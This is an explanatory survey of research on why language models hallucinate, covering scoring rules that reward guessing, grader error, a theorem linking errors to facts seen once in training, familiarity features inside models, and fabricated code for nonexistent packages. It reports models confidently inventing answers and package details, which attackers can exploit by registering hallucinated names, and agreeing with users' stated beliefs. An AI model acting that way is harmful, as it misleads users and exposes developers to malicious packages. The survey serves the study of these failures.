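At a confidence threshold of 75%, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 and an abstention scores 0. (The preprint misprints the penalty as 2.) A model that is 80% sure therefore gains 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2 points on average by answering, while one that is 70% sure loses 0.2. Giving t points for an abstention, where t is the threshold, and nothing for a wrong answer creates the same incentive. Kalai and colleagues mostly use this version because it is easier to explain.

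AA-Omniscience's index sets the penalty for a wrong answer at 1, so it rewards answering only above 50% confidence. There is no particular reason that threshold should suit everyone. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of an elevator. The choice of penalty can also change which model scores higher. On the current AA-Omniscience figures, Fable 5.1 would overtake Gemini 4 Carbon if the penalty were less than about half a point.

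### Open-rubric tests

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. A question might come with a note that an abstention earns 75% credit, that errors cost 3 points, or that the model should make its best guess because only right answers count. The model can then adjust to the stakes. AA-Omniscience partly does this by warning the model against wrong answers, but the warning isn't specific enough for a model that is 40% or 60% sure to determine whether it should answer.

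With an open rubric, Kalai and colleagues' safeguard no longer lowered scores. At a stated penalty of 1, it raised GPT-5's average score from 0.18 to 0.30. With no penalty, accuracy rose slightly, from 50% to 51%. The second comparison is a little generous because the rule now required the model to always answer, so the researchers changed the safeguard to pick the better of two answers. At a penalty of 1, the safeguard also helped all four models when the question didn't include the rule. The penalty seems to account for most of the improvement there, and the open rubric mainly adds a fair way to include tests that have no penalty.

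Stating the rule also shows how much of a model's hallucination rate depends on its willingness to answer. Kalai and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini the SimpleQA questions twice, first without mentioning the scoring and then with an instruction never to abstain:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring not mentioned | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| Told never to abstain | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

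The overall error rate nearly quadrupled although the model's weights, and therefore what it had learned, did not change. Its accuracy also slightly exceeded that of o4-mini, which got 20.2% under the same instruction. OpenAI's newer model was therefore no less knowledgeable than o4-mini, but it was less inclined to guess.

GPT-5-mini's abstentions were mostly well chosen. Assuming its other answers stayed the same, the instruction turned about 62 abstentions in every hundred questions into answers, and only about six of those were right. It was right on 43% of the questions it had originally chosen to answer, so it had some ability to tell which questions it could answer.

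A published hallucination rate can fall because a new model answers more questions correctly, abstains more often, or both. Reporting the shares of correct answers and abstentions alongside the error rate is usually enough to show which happened.

### Do models follow the stated rule?

The proposal assumes that models can act on the threshold they are given. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this on 12 versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion weights. At a stated threshold of 75%, they abstained on an average of 20% of the questions. When Moon added a line telling the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain", the average rose to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have made the models abstain more, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points with the added line and by 5.5 points without it.

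These models apparently responded to the mention of abstaining but only slightly to the threshold. Some of their choices are inconsistent with any fixed level of confidence, such as declining a question at one threshold and answering it at a stricter one. In one of the 12 versions, this inconsistency appeared on 40% of the questions.

To test whether the models just didn't know how confident to be, Moon showed each one its own earlier answer, told it the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. A model told that its answer is 70% likely to be correct should give it at a threshold of 50% but not at 90%. The models averaged 0.04 on a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold.

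Moon also trained one of the models to abstain according to the threshold. With the threshold at 75%, the trained model answered only 1% of the questions, but it answered more than 93% when Moon added the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words". Comparing hallucination rates from those two tests would therefore measure the effect of that sentence.

It is unclear how far this applies to leading models. The four in Kalai and colleagues' study abstained more when the threshold rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four would have scored higher by never answering. In Moon's experiments, models of up to 32 billion weights also barely responded to the threshold. One can fairly argue that poor scores don't make a test bad, and that developers can only train models to follow stated thresholds if someone measures whether they do. But Moon's results mean that a high abstention rate on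 an open-rubric test is not evidence that the model followed the rubric.

An alternative is to apply the threshold outside the model. Moon asks the model whether its answer is true, converts the response into a probability using questions with known answers, and withholds the answer if the probability is too low. At a threshold of 50%, this method scored higher than the "I abstain" line for all 12 versions. But when Moon set up the conversion on one collection of trivia questions and used it on another, it scored worse at a threshold of 75% than never answering. The method needs known answers from the same kind of questions that users will ask.

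A more basic objection to open rubrics is that real users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a model could do well on such tests and still bluff in ordinary conversation. Kalai and colleagues accept this and suggest that tests with unstated penalties could measure whether a model judges the stakes for itself, though someone would have to decide how harmful each error is. They also accept that right, wrong and abstained are crude categories, with no proper place for a hedged answer such as "I would guess 1987".

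A test can let the model answer every question and state its confidence in each answer. Some tests already report calibration error, the gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. Kalai and colleagues object that this doesn't measure hallucination. A model that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but all its answers are still false, and some users will ignore the warning.

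### When the grader is wrong

All of these calculations rely on the grader's marks being correct, but even deciding what counts as an abstention can be hard. Moon's main grader, a language model, counted 20% of one model's replies as abstentions, while a simple program that looked for a phrase such as "I abstain" in the first sentence counted 1%.

Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, give enough detail about their grader to work out what its mistakes do to a rate. They asked models for computer code that cannot exist, for instance code using an invented software package, along with similar requests that can be met. A language model then judged whether each response was a hallucination, a refusal or correct. The researchers labeled 138 of the responses themselves and compared:

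| Human label | Judge: hallucination | Judge: refusal | Judge: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination (45) | 42 | 3 | 0 |
| Refusal (41) | 0 | 41 | 0 |
| Correct (52) | 5 | 0 | 47 |

The judge caught 42 of 45 hallucinations, or 93.3%, and wrongly flagged 5 of the 93 other responses, or 5.4%. It agreed with the humans 94% of the time, which sounds good enough for most purposes. But suppose the same judge reports a hallucination rate of 10% on a new test. If r is the true rate, the judge flags 93.3% of the real hallucinations and 5.4% of everything else:

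observed rate = 0.933 × r + 0.054 × (1 − r)

Solving for r gives

r = (observed rate − 0.054) ÷ (0.933 − 0.054)

An observed rate of 10% thus corresponds to a true rate of about 5.3%. A thousand responses would contain about 53 hallucinations. The judge would catch 49 of them and also flag about 51 good responses, so about half of the reported hallucinations would be false alarms.

The correction matters much less when hallucinations are common. Dasu and colleagues observed a rate of 54% across all their models, which the correction would raise to 55%. As models' error rates fall, the grader's false alarms make up a growing share of the observed rate. Below an observed rate of 5.4%, the formula gives a negative result, a sign that the grader is raising fewer false alarms on the new test than on the old one.

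The formula's accuracy depends on its two percentages, and the second comes from just five responses. If the judge had wrongly flagged nine of the 93 instead of five, an observed 10% would correspond to a true rate of about 0.4%. The five may not all have been mistakes, either. Most of the disagreements concerned responses that used a real package but invented one of its functions, which seems to fit the researchers' own definition of a hallucination.

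The correction also assumes that the new test has a similar mix of correct answers and refusals. All five false alarms were among the 52 correct answers, with none among the 41 refusals. For a model that never refuses, the false alarm rate would therefore be 5/52, or 9.6%, and an observed 10% would mean a true rate of about 0.5%. If a model refused every question it didn't answer wrongly, there would be no false alarms, and the true rate would be nearly 11%. A model that refuses more can therefore lower its measured rate both by making fewer errors and by giving the judge fewer correct answers to mark as wrong. A better correction would estimate the false alarm rate separately for correct answers and refusals, using labeled responses from the model under test.

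Some reference answers are wrong, and a perfect grader would reproduce those errors. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* cites an audit of MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test, that found errors in about 6.5% of the questions. Among the virology questions, a small set, 57% had errors.

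## Why some questions are answered wrongly and others are not

Models tend to be right about common facts, such as Einstein's birthday, and to guess at rare ones. Kalai and colleagues made this idea precise with a theorem that gives a minimum error rate for a model that has been pretrained but not trained further. This minimum depends mainly on the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once in the training data.

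### The singleton theorem

The theorem applies to arbitrary facts, which no pattern predicts. Someone who has read a million birthdays still can't work out the next one. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the publication year of *The Shining*, which a model has to read somewhere, with the inequality 2.345754 < 8.754, which it can get right without having seen it. In the formal version, each question has one correct answer, drawn at random from a list of possible answers and independently of every other question. The training data contains no errors but may include replies of "I don't know".

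The singleton rate matters because it estimates how much is missing from the training data. Suppose the training data consists of 1,000 birthday notices, and 200 of them each name a person who appears in no other notice. The singleton rate is 20%. If one notice is removed at random, there is a 20% chance that the other 999 don't mention that person. By the same reasoning, about 20% of new notices from the same source will name someone who isn't in the training data. Statisticians call this share the missing mass, and the method of estimating it goes back to Alan Turing.

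The singleton rate is the share of notices that are about someone who appears in no other notice. If 200 of 1,000 notices are singletons and the other 800 cover 100 celebrities eight times each, the singleton rate is 20%, even though two-thirds of the 300 people appear only once.

The model can only guess the birthdays of people it has never read about. Since the training data carries no information about these birthdays, Kalai and colleagues' proof treats them as if they were chosen at random after training, so no training method could do better than guessing. Anyone judging whether a proposed birthday for one of these people was valid would be wrong half the time on average, which is 10% of all cases if the missing mass is 20%. The paper also shows that a model's rate of generating errors is at least about twice its rate of misjudging validity, so the model would generate errors in at least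 about 20% of cases.

A model could still avoid errors by abstaining, so the theorem also needs the model to be calibrated, in a rather weak sense. Each birthday has 364 wrong dates, so the test covers all responses to which the model gives a probability above 1/364. These should make up the same share of the model's output as of the real text, and δ (delta) is the gap between the two shares. Pretraining pushes δ toward zero, because if the model gave these responses too much or too little probability overall, scaling their probabilities up or down would improve its predictions. Obituaries nearly always give a date, so a model that imitates obituaries will nearly always give one too, including for people it knows nothing about.

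Let s be the singleton rate, E the number of wrong answers available for each question, and N the number of training examples. Then, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The term 2/E allows for the two valid responses to each question, the right date and "I don't know". The term with N allows for an unrepresentative sample. Kalai and colleagues also show that some calibrated model can keep its error rate below

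s − s/(E + 1) + 13/√N

For birthdays with a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates and perfect calibration, the two formulas give:

| Training examples | Error rate is at least | Some calibrated model achieves at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 10 billion | 19.3% | 20.0% |

With plenty of data, the two limits are nearly equal, which justifies the short version of the theorem, that a singleton rate of 20% means an error rate of at least about 20%. With only 10,000 examples, the correction for sampling would exceed 90 percentage points, making the lower limit useless.

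### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem allows a model to get the once-mentioned facts right. Kalai and colleagues construct such a model for their upper limit. It memorizes every fact in the training data and errs only on people who don't appear in that data. The singletons only help to estimate how often such people come up. Real models presumably also forget some facts that appeared once, which would raise the error rate.

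The limit is also an average over questions that come up in the same proportions as in the training data, so it doesn't identify which questions the model will get wrong. The error rate should be much higher than 20% if a tester picks obscure people, and much lower if the tester asks only about celebrities.

The theorem also does not rule out an error-free model that abstains. A model that memorizes the birthdays it has read and abstains on all others makes no errors. But it abstains in the 20% of cases where real text would give a date, so δ is also about 20% and the lower limit drops to zero or below. Post-training can move a model in this direction. Kalai and colleagues reproduce charts for OpenAI's GPT-4 in which confidence closely matches accuracy on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, but less closely after reinforcement learning. They therefore describe hallucinations as inevitable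 only for base models, and attribute much of the remaining hallucination to scoring that rewards guessing.

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) found the predicted relationship in controlled simulations, where hallucination rose roughly in a straight line with the share of facts seen once (the singleton rate). Miao and Kearns also made models deliberately miscalibrated by giving extra weight to some training examples. In some cases, doing this to 312 examples, about 6% of the data, halved hallucination. These results are good evidence for the theorem's logic, but simulations can't measure the singleton rate of the text used to train a commercial model.

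Uzunoglu and colleagues study unseen facts that are not completely arbitrary. A chemist can guess better than chance which new compounds will have a given property, and a model might too. If half of a model's guesses about unseen facts were right, it should make one correct discovery for every hallucination, and a missing mass of 20% would lead to errors about 10% of the time. The researchers trained models on data with different singleton rates and asked them for chemical formulas and DNA changes that scientists had reported only after the models' training cutoffs. Models trained on more singletons made more correct discoveries. The same tendency to go beyond the training data evidently produces both discoveries and errors.

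A low singleton rate does not guarantee accuracy either. Authors publicize their work, so most publications appear many times in training data, on web pages, in CVs and in other papers' reference lists. Yet models are notorious for inventing citations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

Some errors are not caused by missing facts. DeepSeek-V3 was asked ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK" and answered 2 or 3, although the question contains all the information needed to answer it. A model that receives the word as a few tokens doesn't get the individual letters as input. DeepSeek's R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one.

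### From frequency to a single answer

Predicting an individual answer from how often a fact appears in a model's training data requires knowing that frequency. Outsiders can't search that data for most commercial models, so they use substitutes such as Wikipedia page views or their own sense of what is obscure. These substitutes work tolerably well for groups of questions.

For *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) wrote well-known and obscure questions about events before the training cutoff of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba. The model correctly answered 62% of the 143 well-known questions and 33% of the 153 obscure ones. One of the obscure questions asked who won the Oscar for best actor at the 1968 ceremony. The answer, Rod Steiger, is on the public record and was probably in the training data, but the model confidently named someone else.

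Although the difference between the groups is large, predicting that the model will get every well-known question right and every obscure one wrong would be correct for only 191 of the 296 questions, or 65%. Predicting "wrong" every time would be correct for 53%.

One reason that frequency predicts so imperfectly is that facts interfere with each other. A model may have read the right answer several times and still give a wrong one that it associates more strongly with the question. It seems natural to assume that famous names would cause most of this trouble. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested the idea with questions about scientists that had a right and a wrong candidate, and measured fame by the views, length and external links of each scientist's Wikipedia page. The models actually made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one:

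| Model and setting | Wrong candidate more famous | Wrong candidate not more famous |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, high | 8.2% | 13.5% |
| Claude, low | 17.4% | 34.2% |
| DeepSeek, low | 34.7% | 41.3% |

The same pattern appeared in every model and setting. Perhaps a model has enough information about a very famous scientist to rule them out. The paper instead attributes the errors to specific associations, such as between a person and an institution, award or field. A model might credit a prize to a physicist because it strongly associates her with the prize's subject, even though a date in the question excludes her. Predicting such an error would require knowing how strongly the model associates that physicist with that subject, and general fame is a poor measure of this.

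### When a name seems familiar

The question also affects whether a model answers at all, and researchers have found part of the mechanism inside several models. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down the numbers inside a model into many features. Each feature tends to become active for one recognizable kind of input, and researchers can turn it up or down to see how the output changes.

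In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) looked for features that separate things a model knows about from things it doesn't. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted an item as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. One feature responded to known items such as LeBron James and the film *12 Angry Men*. Another responded to the made-up player Wilson Brown, to "20 Angry Men" and to the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

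The features also affect whether the model answers. The model replied that it had no access to such information when asked when Wilson Brown was born. When the researchers turned up the familiar-name feature, it answered that he was a baseball player born on August 1, 1994. Turning up the unfamiliar-name feature in the smallest model made it refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown items, and could stop it from giving LeBron James's birthplace. Turning up the familiar-name feature had a weaker effect, reducing refusals only slightly on average.

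Researchers at Anthropic found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default whenever a user asks a question. If the question contains a familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, other features suppress this group and the model answers. An unfamiliar name, such as Michael Batkin, doesn't trigger them, so the model replies that it can't find a record of him. When the researchers artificially activated the familiar-name features for Batkin, the model named a sport anyway.

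The mechanism can fail because a model can recognize a name without having learned the requested fact. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Some of the familiar-name features were active, though less than for Michael Jordan, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. Asked the same about a less well-known researcher, it answered that it didn't know. If this mechanism is common, models should be especially likely to invent answers about people with recognizable names but little-known work, and might be less likely to do so about complete unknowns.

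These experiments explain only part of the behavior. The Anthropic researchers had to change the features by unusually large amounts to get interesting effects, and activating the unfamiliar-name features wasn't enough to make the model refuse to answer questions about Michael Jordan. The Karpathy error is a single case, so it shows how a confabulation can arise but not what share of confabulations arise this way.

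Later tests found similar features elsewhere. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) extended the work to Polish and found that suppressing abstention was as easy as inducing it. In *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a forum post, the small Gemma model answered confidently that the Eiffel Tower is in Dubai when asked in Arabic. The familiar-name mechanism still worked normally. It responds to whether the model has an answer ready, even if that answer is wrong.

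Kazei's results show that not every model defaults to "can't answer". In Qwen3-1.7B, he found features associated with refusing but none that marked confabulation in general. The model seems to attempt an answer unless something stops it. All 147 of its refusals were to questions about events after its training cutoff, and almost all opened with a phrase like "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". It never refused an obscure older question, such as one about a 1968 Oscar winner, although it got two-thirds of them wrong. The mention of a recent year apparently triggered the refusals, rather than the model's lack of knowledge.

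Meta's Llama 3.2 3B refused to answer 97.5% of the questions about events after the cutoff that it did not get right, compared with 37% for Qwen. The two models had almost the same overall accuracy, between 30% and 32%. Kazei suspects that post-training determines whether a model refuses or guesses by default, and notes that Meta's post-training for Llama 3 included refusals for questions that the model had confidently answered wrong.

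He also tried to turn Qwen's confabulations into refusals by pushing its internal state in the direction associated with refusing. A strong enough push made 29 of 30 wrong answers open with refusal words, but only 9 became real refusals. In the others, the model began with something like "As of 2024" and then gave an answer. Pushing the opposite way turned 23 of 30 refusals into wrong answers, while 28 of 30 correct answers stayed correct. The model had therefore mostly refused questions it could not answer correctly. The direction controlled how a reply began, but the accuracy of the rest depended on what the model had learned.

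### Requests that cannot be met

With ordinary trivia, it's hard to tell whether a model failed because it never saw a fact, forgot it or confused it with another. Requests that nobody could fulfill avoid this problem. Dasu and colleagues wrote 270 such coding requests by hand, in six programming languages. Some ask for something that a theorem rules out, such as a method that guarantees agreement across an unreliable network even if one computer crashes. Others ask the model to use something plausible that doesn't exist, such as express-fastrouter, which isn't on npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages. A smaller group contains misspelled package names, packages from the wrong programming language, and altered versions of familiar problems.

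The researchers also wrote 91 solvable requests as controls. Each differs from an impossible one by a small edit, such as replacing the invented package with a real one that does the same job. A model that refused everything would do well on the impossible requests but fail the controls. The researchers gave all 361 requests once to each of 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download and which have between 6.7 billion and 671 billion weights. All but one of the models ran at temperature zero.

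Models hallucinated on 54% of the impossible requests and refused 31%. In the remaining 15% they gave a sound answer without refusing, for instance by correcting a misspelled name. On the controls, they wrongly refused only one of 1,547 requests and answered 95% correctly. The best model, MiniMax-M3, hallucinated on 23% of the impossible requests and the worst, CodeLlama 7B, on 90%.

About two-thirds of the hallucinations came without any warning. Asked to use the invented package dotenv-vault-lite, the 671-billion-weight DeepSeek-V3.2 supplied an installation command, a list of options and a security tip. This is more than a nuisance, because an attacker can register a name that models tend to accept and wait for developers to install it. In another 19% of hallucinations, the model noted that the item might not exist or the task might be impossible, then wrote the code anyway. (These two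 shares are approximate, since the grader and the researchers often disagreed about which behavior they were looking at.)

Larger models did much better on theoretical impossibilities but improved far less on invented items:

| Billions of weights | Models | Theoretical impossibilities | Plausible nonexistent items | Nonexistent npm and Rust packages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or fewer | 4 | 84% | 88% | 100% |
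| 14 to 32 | 8 | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 or more | 5 | 32% | 61% | 85% |

The last column is a subset of the one before it. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the study, fabricated code for all 22 nonexistent npm and Rust packages.

The difference makes sense given what a model can learn from text. Textbooks explain at length why certain algorithms are impossible, but nobody publishes a list of packages that don't exist. A model could only infer that a package is fictional from never having seen its name, and it has never seen the names of many real but obscure packages either. Whether someone has published a package called express-fastrouter is close to an arbitrary fact in the theorem's sense. The researchers didn't design the controls to measure how often a more suspicious model would wrongly reject obscure real packages.

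Some of the improvement with size in the table may be due to rounding, because the researchers ran the 12 smaller models with their weights rounded to save memory and the five larger ones at full precision. Larger models also don't always hallucinate less. Qwen2.5-Coder, with 32 billion weights, hallucinated on 37% of all the impossible requests, compared with 53% for the larger DeepSeek-V3.2. MiniMax-M3 was the only model that did well on plausible nonexistent items, hallucinating on 31% of them, but on 28 of the 361 requests it used up its output allowance on reasoning and never answered.

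Models handled a misspelled name of a real package correctly 86% of the time, but they fabricated code for a correctly spelled, fictional npm package 94% of the time. Dasu and colleagues conclude that models refuse requests that look suspicious and comply with those that look ordinary. This fits the familiar-name mechanism, in which "Joordan" registers as unknown, while a name like dotenv-vault-lite consists entirely of familiar parts. But the study didn't look inside the models, and part of the gap has a simpler explanation. The grader counted a response as correct if it used the real package, so a model could pass by writing the usual spelling without noticing the typo, which isn't possible when the package is fictional.

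Models also hallucinated more often when a request presented the task as an example for internal documentation (64% of requests) than when it came from someone who said they were learning the language (43%). Each request appeared in only one framing, so the groups contained different tasks. The 95% interval for the gap between the documentation framing and the two framings that sounded most like a person's question is 8 to 34 percentage points. Asking a model to use a package also implies that the package exists. *PhantomBench* (2026) reports that models often answer that an invented concept doesn't exist when asked directly, but describe it when the question implies that it exists.

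### Random errors or unfamiliar patterns?

Dasu and colleagues also found that knowing the request helps more than knowing the model when predicting whether a response will be a hallucination. The request accounted for 34% of the variance, which measures how much outcomes differ from their average, and the model accounted for 15%.

The remaining 51% is harder to interpret. Some of it must come from particular models having trouble with particular requests, as when a model knows JavaScript well but not Rust. Some may be chance, and the study can't separate the two because it has only one answer per model and request. The percentages also depend on the mix of requests and models. If all 270 requests had named fictional npm packages, nearly every response would have been a hallucination, and knowing the request would have barely helped predict which ones were.

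The requests on which almost every model hallucinated are stronger evidence against randomness. At least 16 of the 17 models hallucinated on 33 of the 270 requests, and all 17 did on 11 of these. If each model hallucinated at its own measured rate but independently of the request, the chance of at least 16 models hallucinating on a given request would be about 1 in 5,700. One would then expect about 0.05 such requests in the whole test.

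These errors are therefore highly regular, at least in where they occur. Ten of the 12 requests for fictional npm packages and six of the ten for fictional Rust packages drew wrong answers from at least 16 models. Many people would probably not have guessed this pattern. Without access to the package registry, a model can more easily explain why no program can solve the halting problem than tell whether a package exists. A programmer who sees a model give that explanation might well assume that it can also tell whether a package exists, since a person could check that in seconds.

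Error rates varied even when the trick was the same as with npm. Fictional Java interfaces fooled the models only 33% of the time, and fictional Python modules 63%. The results also don't show that models invent details consistently. Two models could both accept dotenv-vault-lite as real but describe completely different options for it, and the same model might describe different options on two runs.

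How well an observer can predict a model's next answer depends on the kind of request. Someone who knows only that a request names a fictional npm package can predict a hallucination and expect to be right 94% of the time with these models. For theoretical impossibilities, the average hallucination rate across all 17 models is 52%, so the same prediction would be little better than chance. Knowing the model's size would help, because the rate is 84% for the smallest models and 32% for the largest, but predicting that a large model will recognize the impossibility would still be wrong nearly a third of the time.

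## How wording and conversation change the answer

Dasu and colleagues found a 21-point gap between documentation requests and learners' requests, but it may partly reflect the different tasks in the two groups. To isolate the effect of wording, researchers have to decide what counts as the same question and then ask it in different words.

### When two wordings ask the same thing

*Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) uses a workable rule. Two questions are equivalent if the same facts make an answer right and neither adds a further question. By this standard, "When was Adam Kalai born?" isn't quite equivalent to "What is Adam Kalai's birthday?", because it also invites a year, which the model could get wrong even if it knew the day. Other changes go further:

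| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Equivalent wording | On which day of which month was Adam Kalai born? |
| Missing information | What is this researcher's birthday? |
| False premise | On which day in spring is Adam Kalai's birthday? |
| Implied belief | I think Adam Kalai's birthday is 3 July. Is that right? |
| User's identity | I'm a retired nurse. What is Adam Kalai's birthday? |
| Requested format | What is Adam Kalai's birthday? Reply with numbers only. |

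A model's answer should sometimes change with the prompt. It should respond differently when the user leaves out a name, but the date it gives shouldn't depend on whether the user is a nurse.

Paraphrasing can easily change a question's meaning. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) gives the example of a multiple-choice question that asked for two terms used to describe weather. A paraphrase turned the option "wind direction and amount of erosion" into a clause about how much erosion occurs and which way the wind blows. Both human checkers objected that the question had asked for two terms. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) excluded 19 of 108 pairs of survey questions from its main score for similar changes in meaning, such as replacing "should" with "necessary".

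Leaving out a detail changes the answer much more than rewording the question does. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 142 factual questions, asking each question once in full and once without naming the person or thing it was about. A question about Geronimo became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

| | Right | Wrong | Asked for clarification or declined | Wrong, of questions attempted |
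|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full question | 59.9% | 38.5% | 1.7% | 39.1% |
| Detail missing | 31.8% | 34.5% | 33.7% | 52.0% |

The overall error rate fell slightly, but the error rate among attempted questions rose by 13 points. The two rates moved in opposite directions because the models left a third of the incomplete questions unanswered. Only 27 of the 471 answers they gave to incomplete questions mentioned the missing detail or stated what the model had assumed.

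### The same score with different mistakes

Suppose a model answers ten questions under two equivalent wordings, with these invented results:

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording A | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Wording B | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

The wording determined whether the model was right on four questions, even though the model scored 70% with both wordings. It answered only five questions correctly under both, a difference that comparing the scores alone would miss.

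Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, call this pattern prompt multiplicity. They tested 16 open models, with up to 30 billion weights, on eight multiple-choice tests. Their main measure, ambiguity, is the share of questions on which a model chooses different answers for at least two versions of the prompt. Ambiguity would be 40% in the example above, or 50% if the model gave two different wrong answers to question 3.

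| Model | Test | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across prompts | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B Chat | Med-HALT (medicine) | 34.8% | 0.4 points | 60.5% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Med-HALT | 34.6% | 0.2 points | 31.0% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Wiki-FACTOR (Wikipedia facts) | 48.4% | 1.2 points | 42.3% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 39.3% | 0.8 points | 17.1% |

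The two Llama models are equally accurate on the medical test, but one changed its answer on about twice as many questions.

It may seem odd that the answers to 60% of the questions can change while the score barely moves. The changes mostly cancel out. If a test has 10,000 questions and a new prompt makes 6,000 of them a coin toss, independently of each other, the standard deviation of the score is

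√(6,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ 10,000 ≈ 0.4 percentage points

Ambiguity is a strict measure, though, because a single stray answer among the medical test's 20 versions of a prompt makes a question ambiguous. Ganesh and colleagues therefore also calculate the chance that two randomly chosen prompts lead to the same answer, and treat a question as consistent if this is at least 80%, which allows at most two stray answers in 20. On this more lenient measure, they report that models were consistently right on only 15–20% of the questions in TruthfulQA and Med-HALT, although their accuracy was 25–30%.

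Of the three tests in the table, only Wiki-FACTOR reworded the question, using paraphrases that a program wrote and nobody checked for meaning. For TruthfulQA, the researchers shuffled six example questions that came before the real one. For Med-HALT, they shuffled the answer options, so the 60% figure describes sensitivity to option order, in a model whose accuracy was only 15 points above random guessing among five options.

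Errors on Med-HALT were largely arbitrary, while those on TruthfulQA were mostly persistent. For example, Llama 3 8B Instruct consistently chose Rosa Parks as the first person to refuse to give up her bus seat during the US civil rights movement, though Claudette Colvin had done so nine months earlier. Some of the persistent errors are debatable. The model also chose Enrico Fermi as an American winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics where the test's correct answer was Albert Michelson, but Fermi was a US citizen and Michelson was born in Prussia.

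Ganesh and colleagues found that adding Wikipedia passages to the prompt reduced errors but introduced a new source of variation. Different paraphrases often retrieved different passages, and many persistent errors became arbitrary.

### False premises and confusing questions

A question with a false premise has no correct direct answer, so a model has to challenge the premise. *HalluScore* (Alansari and Luqman, 2026) tested 17 models on 827 Arabic questions, including 69 with false premises. One asks when Saudi Arabia gained independence from colonial rule, although it was never colonized. Another 133 use confusing phrasing, such as asking which Saudi city's name refers to an elderly woman. The answer is Jeddah, which resembles the Arabic word for "grandmother". Human annotators found that every model hallucinated on both types of question.

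The size of the effect is less clear. Alansari and Luqman labeled 360 questions as adversarial, meaning that they were deliberately misleading, and write that these consistently produced higher hallucination rates. Their own results show four exceptions. From the published totals, one can calculate the rate on the remaining 467 questions:

| Model | Adversarial questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
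| GPT-5 | 31% | 21% |
| Qwen3 235B | 54% | 64% |

The questions in the two groups are about different things, so neither row isolates the effect of misleading phrasing. Isolating it would require a second version of each question without the misleading phrasing, as in Sadi and colleagues' pairs.

The overall rates, which range from 25% for GPT-5 to 85% for the Arabic model Noon, are a poor guide to everyday use. The researchers kept 327 questions only because at least three of the 17 models had failed them, and wrote the other 500 to target weaknesses they had noticed. They also told the models to answer briefly and without details, which may have discouraged the models from correcting false premises.

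Models do recognize some false premises. In a side experiment, *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) used the same question templates to ask about invented artworks and research papers and about obscure real ones. The models were more likely to abstain on the invented items and had more trouble with the real ones. The result was nearly the opposite for fictional software packages, so it is too broad to conclude that models accept false premises.

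### Who seems to be asking

A user who states a belief also suggests an answer. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) cites several studies in which a user's certainty or apparent authority made models more likely to agree. A user's stated identity could have a similar but less direct effect, because the model would first have to guess what such a person believes. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) therefore varies identity and opinion separately, though it measures political stance rather than factual accuracy.

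Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency AI*, tested whether models give different facts to different people, out of concern that a model might infer a person's politics and choose its facts to match. Each prompt described one of 100 invented people by details such as age, sex and occupation, then asked for five facts on one of 15 topics, including gun control and abortion access. A program scored how similar in meaning each model's answers were across the invented people, with a maximum score of 1. In the revised version of the study, the scores of 25 models ranged from 0.67 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.91 for Grok 4.

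A model can list different facts each time the same person asks, so those scores alone don't show that identity matters. As a control, the researchers had each model answer one person 100 times on one topic, the health effects of genetically modified food. The meaning of the sentences varied more between people than in the control for 20 of the 25 models, but the organizations and other names mentioned did so for only 14.

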